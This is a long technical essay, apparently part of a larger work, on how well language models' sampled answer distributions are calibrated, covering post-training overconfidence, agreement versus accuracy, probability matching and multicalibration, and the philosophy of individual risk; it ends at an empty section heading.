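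This fits the theory, because training on example answers still minimizes log loss and preference training doesn't. In a simplified example, suppose a model is rewarded for correct answers, and KVOS-TV, KOMO-TV and KING-TV have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of being right. A model that answers in those proportions is right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while a model that always answers KVOS-TV is right 60% of the time. The second model therefore gets more reward on average, but its vote share of 100% overstates its accuracy by 40 percentage points. Log loss would penalize it without limit, because it gives zero probability to answers that are sometimes right.

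Real training doesn't have to go that far, and direct evidence that it narrows the answer distribution can be thin. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward). The share of math problems the model solved in a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. A narrower answer distribution would have this effect, but the test had only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to one problem.

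Other papers also find overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's confidence rises during reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness, which worsens its overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence instead of counting draws, and also found post-trained models significantly worse calibrated than base models.

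### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning disrupts calibration even in base models. The base models that were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first.

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons first (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated in nearly all tests | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

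The theory explains the loss of calibration. On a hard problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps, which is why reasoning helps. Without a prediction at the start, it can't make the correction that would calibrate its answers.

The base models come out underconfident because the test scores the most common answer. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 70% of the time, and its errors produce many different wrong numbers. The correct number is then the most common answer on nearly every problem, so the most common answer is right almost 100% of the time but makes up only 70% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but had only a small lead. Scattered errors helped Galton's crowd in a similar way.

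If the slips tend to lead to the same wrong number, that number can win the vote with a large share, and the model looks overconfident. This might have happened to the post-trained models on the harder mathematics problems.

### Evidence from long answers and reasoning models

A benchmark in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. The team collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from post-trained and reasoning models with open weights, including gpt-oss, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral. The answers were long, averaging about 2,400 tokens on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Agreement among sampled answers was well calibrated across models and datasets.

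The probabilities of single tokens were very different. When a model had to answer with one letter, many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it was right. The gpt-oss and Magistral models did this too, while the probabilities from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were more spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but those methods aren't public.

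Part of the conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues comes from what each group measured. On the multiple-choice datasets, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. With only two verdicts, wrong answers can't scatter as they do on an open question. The main comparison between methods also uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when a model is poorly calibrated. For example, a model that is right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time when its vote shares are 70%, 80% and 90% has a perfect correlation but is overconfident by 20 points at each level.

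Besides reporting correlations, Müller and colleagues plotted vote shares against accuracy and judged them well aligned. But they used 250 questions per dataset and ten draws per prompt, so the vote shares are coarse. The benchmark is strong evidence that agreement stays informative after post-training and long reasoning, but weaker evidence that a 70% share means a 70% chance of being right, particularly on open questions.

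In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured resolution instead of calibration. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and measured how often a question the model got right had a higher vote share than one it got wrong. Chance would give 50%. With eight draws per question, the figure was 79% in mathematics, about 76% in other scientific and technical subjects, and 71% in the humanities, with law alone at 67%. In a separate comparison using one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, agreement was a much weaker signal of correctness after long reasoning than after short answers.

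On questions that are easy for a model, vote shares can look calibrated without helping to identify its mistakes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the US law school admission test, asking each question five times. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of a set of 1,037 questions correctly on its first attempt. If it gave the same answer to each question every time, its vote shares of 100% would be close to its accuracy but wouldn't help identify its dozen or so mistakes. Ku found that taking the most common of the five answers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. A possible explanation is that models tend to repeat their wrong answers, though the best models also had few mistakes to correct.

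### Drift in long texts

Another problem with long responses is that models build on their own errors. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy per token of the text a model writes, which measures how spread out its choices are, with the model's log loss per token on text that people wrote. A model is *entropy calibrated* if the two are equal, meaning that it is as uncertain when writing as its errors on human text justify.

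Cao and colleagues had base models continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. One explanation is that a model sometimes picks a rare token, which becomes part of the text it continues and leads it further from what a human would write.

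Larger models did little better on prose. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues consider typical for prose, cutting the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. The error fell faster on computer code.

Lower temperatures and post-training both reduce entropy, which helps explain how assistants can write long, coherent answers. But they also raise the log loss on human text, which means the model covers less of what people might write. In the largest post-trained models, entropy ended up too low.

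Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle if another model can predict how much entropy will follow each possible next token. The method is far too slow to use because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. As in Nakkiran and colleagues' account, calibrating the whole response depends on predicting how it will continue.

Entropy calibration doesn't measure whether answers are right. A model can drift in its wording and still give its top answer with a well-calibrated probability, so these results don't contradict the finding about short answers from base models.

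### Training the answer distribution itself

Some researchers now train models so that their sampled answers agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, start from the observation that an ordinary correctness reward treats all wrong answers alike. Eight samples that repeat one wrong answer get the same reward as eight different wrong answers, although the first set looks far more confident.

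Their method, CSR, draws eight responses to each training question and compares each one with the other seven. If q is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and a is the fraction of the others that agree with it, the calibration reward is

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

Suppose five draws say KVOS-TV, which is right, two say KOMO-TV and one says KING-TV. Each KVOS-TV draw agrees with four of the other seven and gets a calibration reward of 0.57. Each KOMO-TV draw agrees with one and gets 0.86, and the KING-TV draw agrees with none and gets 1. The wrong answers get more than the right one, so this reward can't raise accuracy by itself. A model that is nearly always wrong can get close to the maximum if its wrong answers differ from one another. Yu and colleagues therefore add the usual correctness reward and give the calibration reward more weight as training goes on.

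They trained three models on 10,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset and tested them on that dataset and three others. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model family | Before this training | Correctness reward only | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen | 25.9 | 25.8 | 11.1 |
| Mistral | 20.1 | 20.6 | 13.0 |

Training with the correctness reward alone barely changed the gap, so this kind of training doesn't always do much damage. CSR cut the gap by a third to more than half, but accuracy was somewhat lower than with the correctness reward alone. On HotpotQA, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 19% to 31% with the correctness reward and to 27% with CSR.

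Yu and colleagues compute these gaps from a confidence score based on the entropy of the whole answer distribution, not from the top answer's vote share. A 60/30/10 split gets a score of 41%. The reward doesn't favour splits that match each answer's chance of being right. Suppose the three stations have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of being right and the two rewards have equal weight. A model that always answers KVOS-TV gets an average total reward of 1.2, while one that answers in those proportions gets about 1.03. CSR therefore pushes towards full agreement on answers that are probably right, and its better calibration seems to come largely from separating right answers from wrong ones.

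*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to sample from a distribution requested in the prompt. The skill carried over from mathematical distributions to requests in ordinary language, but some models got worse at arithmetic. For a factual question, a model that can produce a 60/30/10 split on request still has to work out that this split is the right one.

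Researchers also train models to state their confidence because, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration.

### What this means for deployed systems

The best evidence for calibration comes from base models that answer immediately at temperature 1. A typical chatbot has gone through post-training, often reasons before it answers and may run at another temperature. Del and colleagues used the settings recommended by each model's developers, which were a temperature of 1 for gpt-oss-20b and a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus cut-off of 95% for their Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models.

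If a single token decides the answer, the second group of settings turns a 60/30/10 split into roughly 76/24/0. When a model reasons at length, the same settings affect thousands of tokens, so nobody can work out the new split from the temperature alone. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found that picking a fixed temperature by rule of thumb leads to systematic miscalibration.

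Post-training and low temperatures tend to raise the top answer's share, while scattered reasoning errors lower it, so these effects could offset each other and leave a product close to calibrated by accident. Before treating a 70% vote share as a 70% chance of being right, a developer has to test the model against an answer key, using the product's settings and the kinds of question its users ask. Without such a test, a higher share is still a reason to trust an answer more, but the share can't be read as a probability.

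## What one draw from a calibrated distribution tells its reader

Suppose the model in the KOMO-TV example is fully calibrated, so that when it splits its draws 60/30/10 among three answers, those answers are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A user who asks one of these questions gets a single draw, which is right less than 60% of the time because it isn't always the top answer.

### How often one draw is right

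If a model draws one answer to each of 1,000 questions with this split, it gives its top answer on about 600 of them and is right on 60% of those, or 360. It gives its second answer on about 300 and is right on 90, and its third on about 100 and is right on 10. That makes 460 right answers, whereas a user who always got the top answer would have 600.

Each probability counts twice, once because the sampler has to pick the answer and once because the answer has to be true. The sampler's pick has no bearing on which answer is true, so the two probabilities multiply. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the probabilities in the answer distribution, then

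chance that one draw is right = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

chance that the top answer is right = the largest of s₁, s₂, s₃, …

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the first quantity the predicted accuracy, because it is the accuracy a model would have if its probabilities were correct. For an 80/20 split it is 68%, compared with 80% for the top answer.

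With two possible answers, drawing at random loses the most accuracy compared with choosing the more likely answer when the split is 75/25. A draw is then right 62.5% of the time, rather than 75%. At 50/50, the two methods are equally accurate. With more than two answers, accuracy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the top answer has 60% and a single rival has the other 40%, a draw is right 52% of the time. If that 40% is spread over hundreds of answers, a draw is right only about 36% of the time.

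The 46% figure applies to a user who knows that the split is 60/30/10 but not which of the three answers they got. A user who has seen all the draws knows that KOMO-TV has a 30% chance of being right. Most users don't know the split or their answer's share of it. At most, they can look up the model's average accuracy over many questions, which a benchmark reports when it scores one response per question.

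If only top-answer calibration holds, the formula no longer works. The top answer still comes up 60% of the time and is right 60% of the time, which contributes 36 percentage points. The rest depends on how often the other answers are right, which top-answer calibration doesn't determine. A draw could be right anywhere from 36% of the time, if the other two answers are never right, to 48%, if the second answer is right whenever the first is wrong. In the earlier example, where the model's second and third answers are each right 5% of the time, a draw is right 38% of the time. The main tests by Nakkiran and colleagues concern top-answer calibration, so 46% is an assumption even for the base models that did well in them.

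If a model is badly miscalibrated, a draw can be right more often than the top answer. In another of Kirsch and Gal's examples, answer A is true 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 20%. A draw is then right 38% of the time and the top answer 30%.

### The true answer as one more draw

When a fully calibrated model splits its answers 60/30/10, its most common answer is correct on 60% of such questions, the next on 30%, and the last on 10%. One draw is therefore correct 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), which is also how often two independent draws agree. The two rates are equal for any split, so over a whole set of questions, the average accuracy of one draw equals the rate at which two draws agree. Agreement can be measured without an answer key, so a calibrated model's accuracy could be too.

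Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found this equality in image classifiers (*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, 2021). They trained the same kind of network twice on the same images, changing only the random starting weights, and counted how often the two networks labeled a new image differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the networks were wrong on 33.7% of images and disagreed on 30.7%. When the two networks also learned from different images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. Two networks that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none of them to two thirds.

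Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that error and disagreement are not equal on each picture. The networks disagree more than they err on many pictures and err more than they disagree on many others, but the differences cancel out. This rules out the simple explanation that every network gets the easy pictures right and guesses at random on the rest, because error and disagreement would then be equal on each picture.

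Calibration explains why the rate at which two networks disagree can match their average error rate. Suppose the only labels are cat and dog, and take all the pictures that 70% of networks label as cats. Two networks chosen at random disagree on such a picture 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If the networks are calibrated as a group, 70% of these pictures show cats, and the error rate on them is 30%. The other 30% show dogs, and the error rate on them is 70%. The error rate across all these pictures is therefore also 42%, although it differs from the disagreement rate on the cats and the dogs taken separately.

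Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality needs less than full calibration. It holds if, among all answers given the same probability, across all questions and ranks, the fraction that are right equals that probability. For example, answers given a 30% probability are right 30% of the time. This is much easier to check for a language model than full calibration, because the number of possible answers doesn't matter. Top-answer calibration is still too weak, since the model whose second and third answers are each right 5% of the time agrees with itself on 46% of questions but is right on 38%.

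The proof also covers a single calibrated network if someone draws two labels from its probabilities, which is much like asking a language model the same question twice. But the experiments all use image classifiers.

Kirsch and Gal consider the theorem nearly trivial because the disagreement rate is the error that the model's probabilities predict, and the calibration condition requires the predicted and actual errors to match. They also call the method circular. An evaluator needs the true answers to know whether a model is calibrated on new questions, and could use those answers to measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues concede that if calibration is not known beforehand, checking it would defeat the purpose.

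Kirsch and Gal then used 25 networks and CIFAR-10 to test whether calibration can be assumed. Calibration got worse on the pictures where the networks disagreed more, and worse again on a dataset that mixed in pictures from another source. Yet the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, which the calibration measures don't explain. Disagreement may therefore be a better guide to accuracy than the theory justifies, at least for image classifiers.

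For chatbots, the circularity is a serious problem because post-training often makes models overconfident, and an overconfident model's answers agree with each other more often than they are right. Even without calibration, disagreement sets a minimum error rate when each question has only one right answer. If two draws differ on 40% of questions, at least one of them is wrong each time, so the model is wrong at least 20% of the time. If the model were calibrated, its error rate would be exactly 40%. High agreement alone doesn't guarantee accuracy.

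### Two models with the same accuracy

Calibrated models can differ greatly in ways that a single answer doesn't show. For example, an *even model* might split its draws on every question 50/50 between the right answer and one wrong answer. A *patchy model* might always give the right answer to half the questions, but spread its draws on the other half over a thousand answers and almost never be right. Both are fully calibrated, and one draw from either is right about half the time.

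A proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a calibrated model much like the patchy one. The model sometimes outputs "I don't know." When it answers, it is always right on questions its training data covered, and it chooses uniformly at random from the possible answers to the others.

A user who gets one flat answer has a 50% chance of being right with either model. A second draw changes this for only one of them:

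| | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| One draw is right | 50% | About 50% |
| Two draws agree | 50% | About 50% |
| First draw is right, given that the second agrees | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| First draw is right, given that the second differs | 50% | Nearly 0% |
| Three draws all agree | 25% | About 50% |

If the patchy model gives the same answer twice, it almost certainly gets that question right, and if its two answers differ, it almost certainly doesn't. With the even model, the second draw is equally likely to match the first or differ from it. If it differs, the user learns both candidates but still has no reason to prefer either.

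The overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish the models either, since it equals accuracy for both. An evaluator without an answer key would need a third draw on each question. With an answer key, two draws are enough. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows this for yes-or-no decisions. The even model gets exactly one of its two draws right on half the questions, and the patchy model almost never does.

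The usual way of scoring confidence also misses the difference. Suppose both models attach a confidence of 50% to every answer. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With one response per question, every gap is 0.5, so both models score 0.25. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, propose comparing confidence with the model's *expected accuracy* on each question, which is the fraction of all its possible draws that are right. Writing this fraction as μ, they prove that

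score against single responses = score against expected accuracy + average of μ(1 − μ)

The last term measures the luck in the draw. For the even model, μ is 0.5 on every question, so the confidence of 50% is right and all of the 0.25 comes from luck. For the patchy model, μ is close to 1 or 0, so luck contributes almost nothing. Nearly all of the 0.25 comes from a confidence that is too low on half the questions and too high on the other half.

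Yang and colleagues estimated μ from 100 responses per question for three open-weight models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Their scores for a baseline that assigns confidence at random let us calculate the average of μ(1 − μ), and twice that average is the chance that exactly one of two draws is right. That chance is between 9% and 14% on TriviaQA and between 19% and 24% on GPQA, depending on the model. It would be 50% for the even model and about 0% for the patchy model. The comparison is rough because the real models aren't right exactly half the time, but it suggests that they usually get a particular question consistently right or consistently wrong.

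There are many exceptions. Among the TriviaQA questions Olmo got wrong on a single draw, expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. So a wrong answer may be to a question the model would nearly always get right.

A second draw helped with the patchy model because its wrong answers were scattered, but consistency alone doesn't make a second draw useful. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that is wrong every time also gives the same answer every time. In one of Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 judged whether a sentence answered a question. Two calls gave different verdicts on about 0.6% of the examples, so the second call did almost nothing to separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

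Open models can also repeat their mistakes when many answers are available. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that produce text by refining a whole draft in steps. Answers were more likely to be right when more runs agreed. But in 4.9% of the sample, the answers were highly concentrated and the most common one was wrong. These cases made up 13.4% of all errors, and in nearly all of them, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer. In a fully calibrated model, an answer with a probability of 100% would never be wrong.

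### When one sample is enough

People who answer with one draw from what they know also give up accuracy. Suppose a prize is behind the left door 70% of the time and behind the right door otherwise. Someone who always picks left wins 70% of the time. In experiments like this, people often pick left on only about 70% of tries, a habit psychologists call *probability matching*. They win about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), the same accuracy as a single draw from a calibrated 70/30 split.

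Vul and colleagues asked how much accuracy people lose by relying on so few samples, and whether it could be worth losing. They consider someone who has accurate beliefs about two options, draws k samples from those beliefs and goes with the majority. Let p be the probability that the better option is right, and q the probability that most of the samples favour it. Then

accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

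The first term is the probability that the person picks the better option and it turns out to be right. The second is the probability that they pick the worse option and it turns out to be right. With one sample, q equals p, so accuracy is again the sum of squares. With three samples and p at 70%, at least two favour the better option 78.4% of the time, and accuracy rises to 61.4%.

The table shows the formula's results for several numbers of samples. The third column averages over all values of p from 50% to 100%, as Vul and colleagues do when the person doesn't know p. The last column assumes that each decision takes ten seconds to act on, plus one second per sample.

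| Samples | Accuracy when p is 70% | Average accuracy | Right decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50% | 180 |
| 1 | 58% | 66.7% | 218 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 70% | 194 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 71.4% | 171 |
| Always the better option | 70% | 75% | |

The first sample adds almost 17 percentage points to average accuracy, and the next two together add just over three. Extra samples help most when p is around 70%. They help less near 50%, where even knowing p exactly is little better than guessing, and near 100%, where the first sample nearly always gives the better option.

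One sample is the best choice in the last column because sampling takes time. Someone who takes three samples gets a larger share of decisions right but makes fewer of them. In an extreme case that Vul and colleagues describe, a sample takes as long as an action, and guessing is the better policy. In 100 seconds, a person could make 100 random guesses and expect 50 to be right, or make 50 decisions with one sample each and get at most 50 right.

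Accuracy matters more when a wrong decision cancels out a right one. In the ten-second example, one sample yields a net gain of 109 decisions per hour and three samples yield 111. Vul and colleagues also tried rules that let the person stop early once the samples favoured one option, and the best average number of samples hardly changed. With up to 32 options, many more samples can be worthwhile if each is quick enough, but one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times.

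This explains well how a well-informed person could sensibly answer with a single draw. But it concerns how many decisions a person gets right over a long run, and a single draw is still right only 58% of the time when p is 70%. It also depends on conditions that often don't hold for someone reading a chatbot's answer.

Saving time by drawing only one sample helps only if another decision is always waiting. A patient who wants to know whether two drugs are safe together has one question and can easily wait a few more seconds for the answer. Extra draws from a language model also need not take much longer, since a server can produce many at once. They still use computing power, but producing only one saves the company that runs the model money, while a wrong answer harms the user. Even for people, Vul and colleagues describe their estimate that an action takes about ten times as long as a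 sample as speculation. They add that more samples become worthwhile when a person can reuse them for several decisions.

The calculation also gives every decision the same stakes. Vul and colleagues illustrate the danger with Russian roulette, where one of a revolver's six chambers holds a bullet. Someone who imagines a single outcome will imagine an empty chamber five times out of six and may pull the trigger. Even with five samples, there is a 40% chance that none includes the bullet. If the person only counts how many samples favour each choice, more samples make things worse, because a majority will nearly always favour pulling the trigger. The person has to weigh each outcome by how bad it is. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might do this by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, which would make those outcomes seem more likely than they are.

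People seem to take more samples when the stakes are higher. Across 25 studies of probability matching, Vul and colleagues compared how much money participants could gain by always choosing the better option with how many samples their choices implied. The correlation was 0.61, though with so few studies the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The studies also differed in other ways that could have affected the result.

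Finally, the argument assumes that errors do little enough harm for acting to be better than holding back. Suppose a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses two, so that acting is worthwhile only if the answer is right more than two thirds of the time. The top answer meets that threshold when p is above 67%, but a single draw is less accurate and meets it only when p is above about 79%. At a 70/30 split, it is therefore worth acting on the top answer but not on a single draw. A user who sees only one unhedged response knows neither the split nor whether the response is the top answer.

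## Whether calibration can hold for a single question

A user who sees all the draws still can't tell whether the top answer's share is right for the question at hand or only on average. Take 200 questions on which a model's top answer always has an 80% share:

| Topic | Questions | Share of top answer | Times right |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 100 | 80% | 95 |
| Law | 100 | 80% | 65 |
| Both | 200 | 80% | 160 |

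The top answer is right on 160 of the 200 questions, so calibration across the set is perfect. But a user who asks law questions and expects one in five answers to be wrong will find that more than one in three are wrong.

### Average, group-wise and individual calibration

*Average calibration*, the ordinary kind, is calibration over all questions together. *Group-wise calibration* must hold within each listed group of questions, such as history or law. *Individual calibration* requires the probability to be right for each question. The model in the table is calibrated on average but not within each group.

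Each property implies the weaker ones before it. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, add a level just below individual calibration. This level requires the probabilities to be calibrated within every sufficiently large group, even one chosen by an adversary looking for errors.

Language models' calibration differs between groups of questions. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12,000 factual questions with varying numbers of right answers. Accuracy rose with the number of right answers, but estimated confidence fell, because draws that give different right answers count as disagreement. A model asked to name a Canadian province could split its draws evenly over all ten and be right every time. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examines eight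 model families in over 100 languages and finds systematic differences in calibration between English and the other languages.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed *multicalibration*, which means calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so a question can count as law, as American and as a question about a date. For every group S and every probability v, the following has to hold, apart from a few exceptions for very small sets:

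| v − (share of cases in S with forecast v that come true) | ≤ α

The permitted error α might be two percentage points. The groups were originally groups of people, such as loan applicants in a disadvantaged community. A bank could predict the community's average chance of repaying for every applicant there. Its predictions would be calibrated on the community as a whole, but it could still turn away members who were very likely to repay. Multicalibration rules this out if the collection includes a group made up of those members.

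The usual method starts with any set of probabilities and repairs them one group at a time. It looks for a group and a probability that don't match, replaces the probability with the observed frequency, and looks again. In the example, it would change 80% to 95% for history and to 65% for law. Each repair lowers the Brier score by

share of all cases repaired × (size of the correction)²

Each topic is half the set and each repair is 15 points, so each repair lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.011. Together, the two repairs lower the score from 0.16 to 0.1375. The score can't fall below zero, so the repairs have to stop eventually.

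Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the repaired forecasts are at least as accurate as the original ones, and that computing them takes only slightly more work than deciding which groups a case belongs to. In their simplest bound, the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows steeply as the groups or the permitted error get smaller.

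The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, and the collection can't include every possible group. Being calibrated on the 35 law questions that the model gets wrong, for example, would mean giving those answers a probability of 0%, which requires knowing in advance that they are wrong. After the results are in, an auditor can always find a group that did better or worse than forecast, possibly just by luck. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the collection to groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out beforehand.

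Even a sensible list of topics can leave large errors in place, as Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found with answers from Qwen3-8B. They took a separate score for how likely each answer was to be right and multicalibrated it by topic. On computer security questions with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks fine. They then split the answers by what the model had written while reasoning:

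| Reasoning before the answer | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The accuracy figures are rough, because the second group had 53 answers and the percentages imply that the first had 34, but the gap is too large to be chance. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, the Brier score fell by a further 4.5% to 15% on four benchmarks. All of this requires questions with known answers, drawn from the domain where the scores will be used.

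### One question and one outcome

Splitting computer security by the style of reasoning improved the probabilities, and a further split might improve them again. But repeated splitting will not lead to the true probability for one question. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) explains why, using the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months.

An insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or among those who also share Sam's smoking and drinking habits. Sam belongs to both groups, but their death rates differ. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the *reference class problem*. Adding more detail makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until Sam is the only one left and the death rate is either 0% or 100%. Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid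 methods in medicine often give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors.

A question for a language model also belongs to many classes. Suppose a user asks what year a court decided a famous case, and the top answer has an 80% share. That answer has a 95% chance of being right if the question is classed as history, and 65% if it is classed as law. The most relevant class is questions about the dates of court cases, but the evaluator might have only eight earlier examples. If the model got six of them right, the estimate is 75%, but with so few questions it could easily be off by 15 points or more.

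As with a single rain forecast, one outcome doesn't settle which figure was correct. A wrong answer would be seven times as likely at 65% as at 95%, but possible at either. Asking again doesn't provide a second outcome to compare with the forecast, because the year the court decided the case is fixed.

Dawid therefore starts with a forecaster's individual probabilities and asks what long-run frequencies could show about them. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated on average but fails a test on only the odd-numbered days. The strictest fair test lets the checker pick days using anything the forecaster could have known, such as Tuesdays that follow two rainy days. Dawid had proved in 1982 that if two forecasters work from the same information and both pass every test of this kind, their probabilities must eventually agree.

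This comes close to giving each case its own correct probability, but only in the long run. A forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of days and still pass, so the tests never determine the probability for one particular day. Also, no method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass.

The agreed probabilities also depend on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knows only that a model gave its top answer 80% of the time should put the chance that the answer is correct at 80%. Someone who also knows the topic should say 95% or 65%, depending on the topic. These forecasts are consistent because the probabilities for individual topics average out to 80%. According to Dawid, anyone who has the more detailed information should use it.

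### Whether a single case has a probability

On the frequency view, a probability describes a class and not any one of its members. We can say that 65% of the law answers are right, but "this answer has a 65% chance of being right" is at best shorthand for that. An advantage of this view is that every test of calibration is a test of frequencies, but people have to act on single cases. After the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, US President Barack Obama said that whether bin Laden was there had been "a 55/45 situation". That figure seems to mean something even though no obvious class of similar raids gives 55%.

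Others hold that single cases do have probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper thought of probability as a *propensity*, a physical tendency of a particular set-up. A coin about to be tossed has a tendency to land heads, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill even if nobody ever eats it. This view fits language model sampling well. If the token probabilities give KVOS-TV a total of 60%, the next draw has a 60% chance of being KVOS-TV, even if nobody ever asks the question again.

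The propensity view fits settled facts much less well. Bin Laden was in the compound or he wasn't, so any objective chance that he was there is 0% or 100%. Dawid notes that even for a future event, the view offers little guidance on finding the chance except by looking at frequencies.

*Personal probability* avoids this difficulty by treating a probability as the odds at which a particular person, with particular information, would bet. People can bet on where a series debuted as well as on tomorrow's weather, so a single case has a well-defined probability even when the facts are settled. But two people can assign different probabilities to the same answer, and it isn't obvious why anyone else should care about either.

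The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed how personal probabilities connect to frequencies. Suppose someone regards a long series of questions as *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of right and wrong answers doesn't affect how likely they think the series is. They must then believe that the share of right answers will settle at some value and, on learning that value, must use it as the probability for each question. This justifies applying the 80% to a single question for someone who can't tell the 200 questions apart, but not once they learn which ones are about law.

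Dawid favours the personal view and denies that objective individual risks exist. For questions with settled answers, this seems right to us. The personal view lets a user say that an answer has a 65% chance of being right, given what the user knows, and a record of similar forecasts can show whether such statements deserve trust. People who believe in objective chances can still apply them to coins and radioactive atoms without claiming that a settled fact has a 65% chance of being true.

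### What randomised forecasts can achieve

Zhao and colleagues proved that the same difficulty arises for forecasts of numbers, such as credit scores, where each forecast is a distribution of possible values. A *deterministic* forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same case, and they showed that no test on a finite set of data can verify that such a forecaster is individually calibrated. For any deterministic forecaster and any test it can pass, there is a possible world where its forecasts are badly off for practically every case, yet it still passes at least as often.

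Chance might determine each outcome at the last moment, or it might have settled each outcome long ago. If no case comes up twice, the data look the same either way. But if the outcomes were already settled, each case has only one possible outcome, so a forecast that spreads its probability over many values is wrong about every case.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by making the forecast random. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for the weight of Galton's ox is 1,150 pounds and the true weight is 1,198. If the forecast is always centred on 1,150, its median is too low every time. Now suppose the forecaster shifts the centre up or down at random, typically by 200 pounds, and reports a margin of error of the same size. The median is then too low about 59% of the time. With shifts of 500 pounds, it is too low about 54% of the time, close to the 50% that calibration requires. The forecasts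 become nearly calibrated for this one ox, but much vaguer.

Individual calibration can be worth its drawbacks when people look for errors to exploit. If a bank's credit forecasts are calibrated only on average, people who know the bank overrates them can apply for loans in large numbers. In a simulation, training for individual calibration earned the bank less when customers applied at random but more when they exploited its mistakes.

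Individual calibration means less for a randomized forecast than for a fixed one. The guarantee comes from randomness the forecaster added, not from knowing more about the case, and it disappears if someone averages the random forecasts. A forecaster can satisfy it perfectly with useless forecasts, so Zhao and colleagues also reward forecasts that concentrate near the true value. Their results cover numerical predictions, and a user could not use them to check whether an 80% share is right for one law question.

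### Learning from pairs of answers

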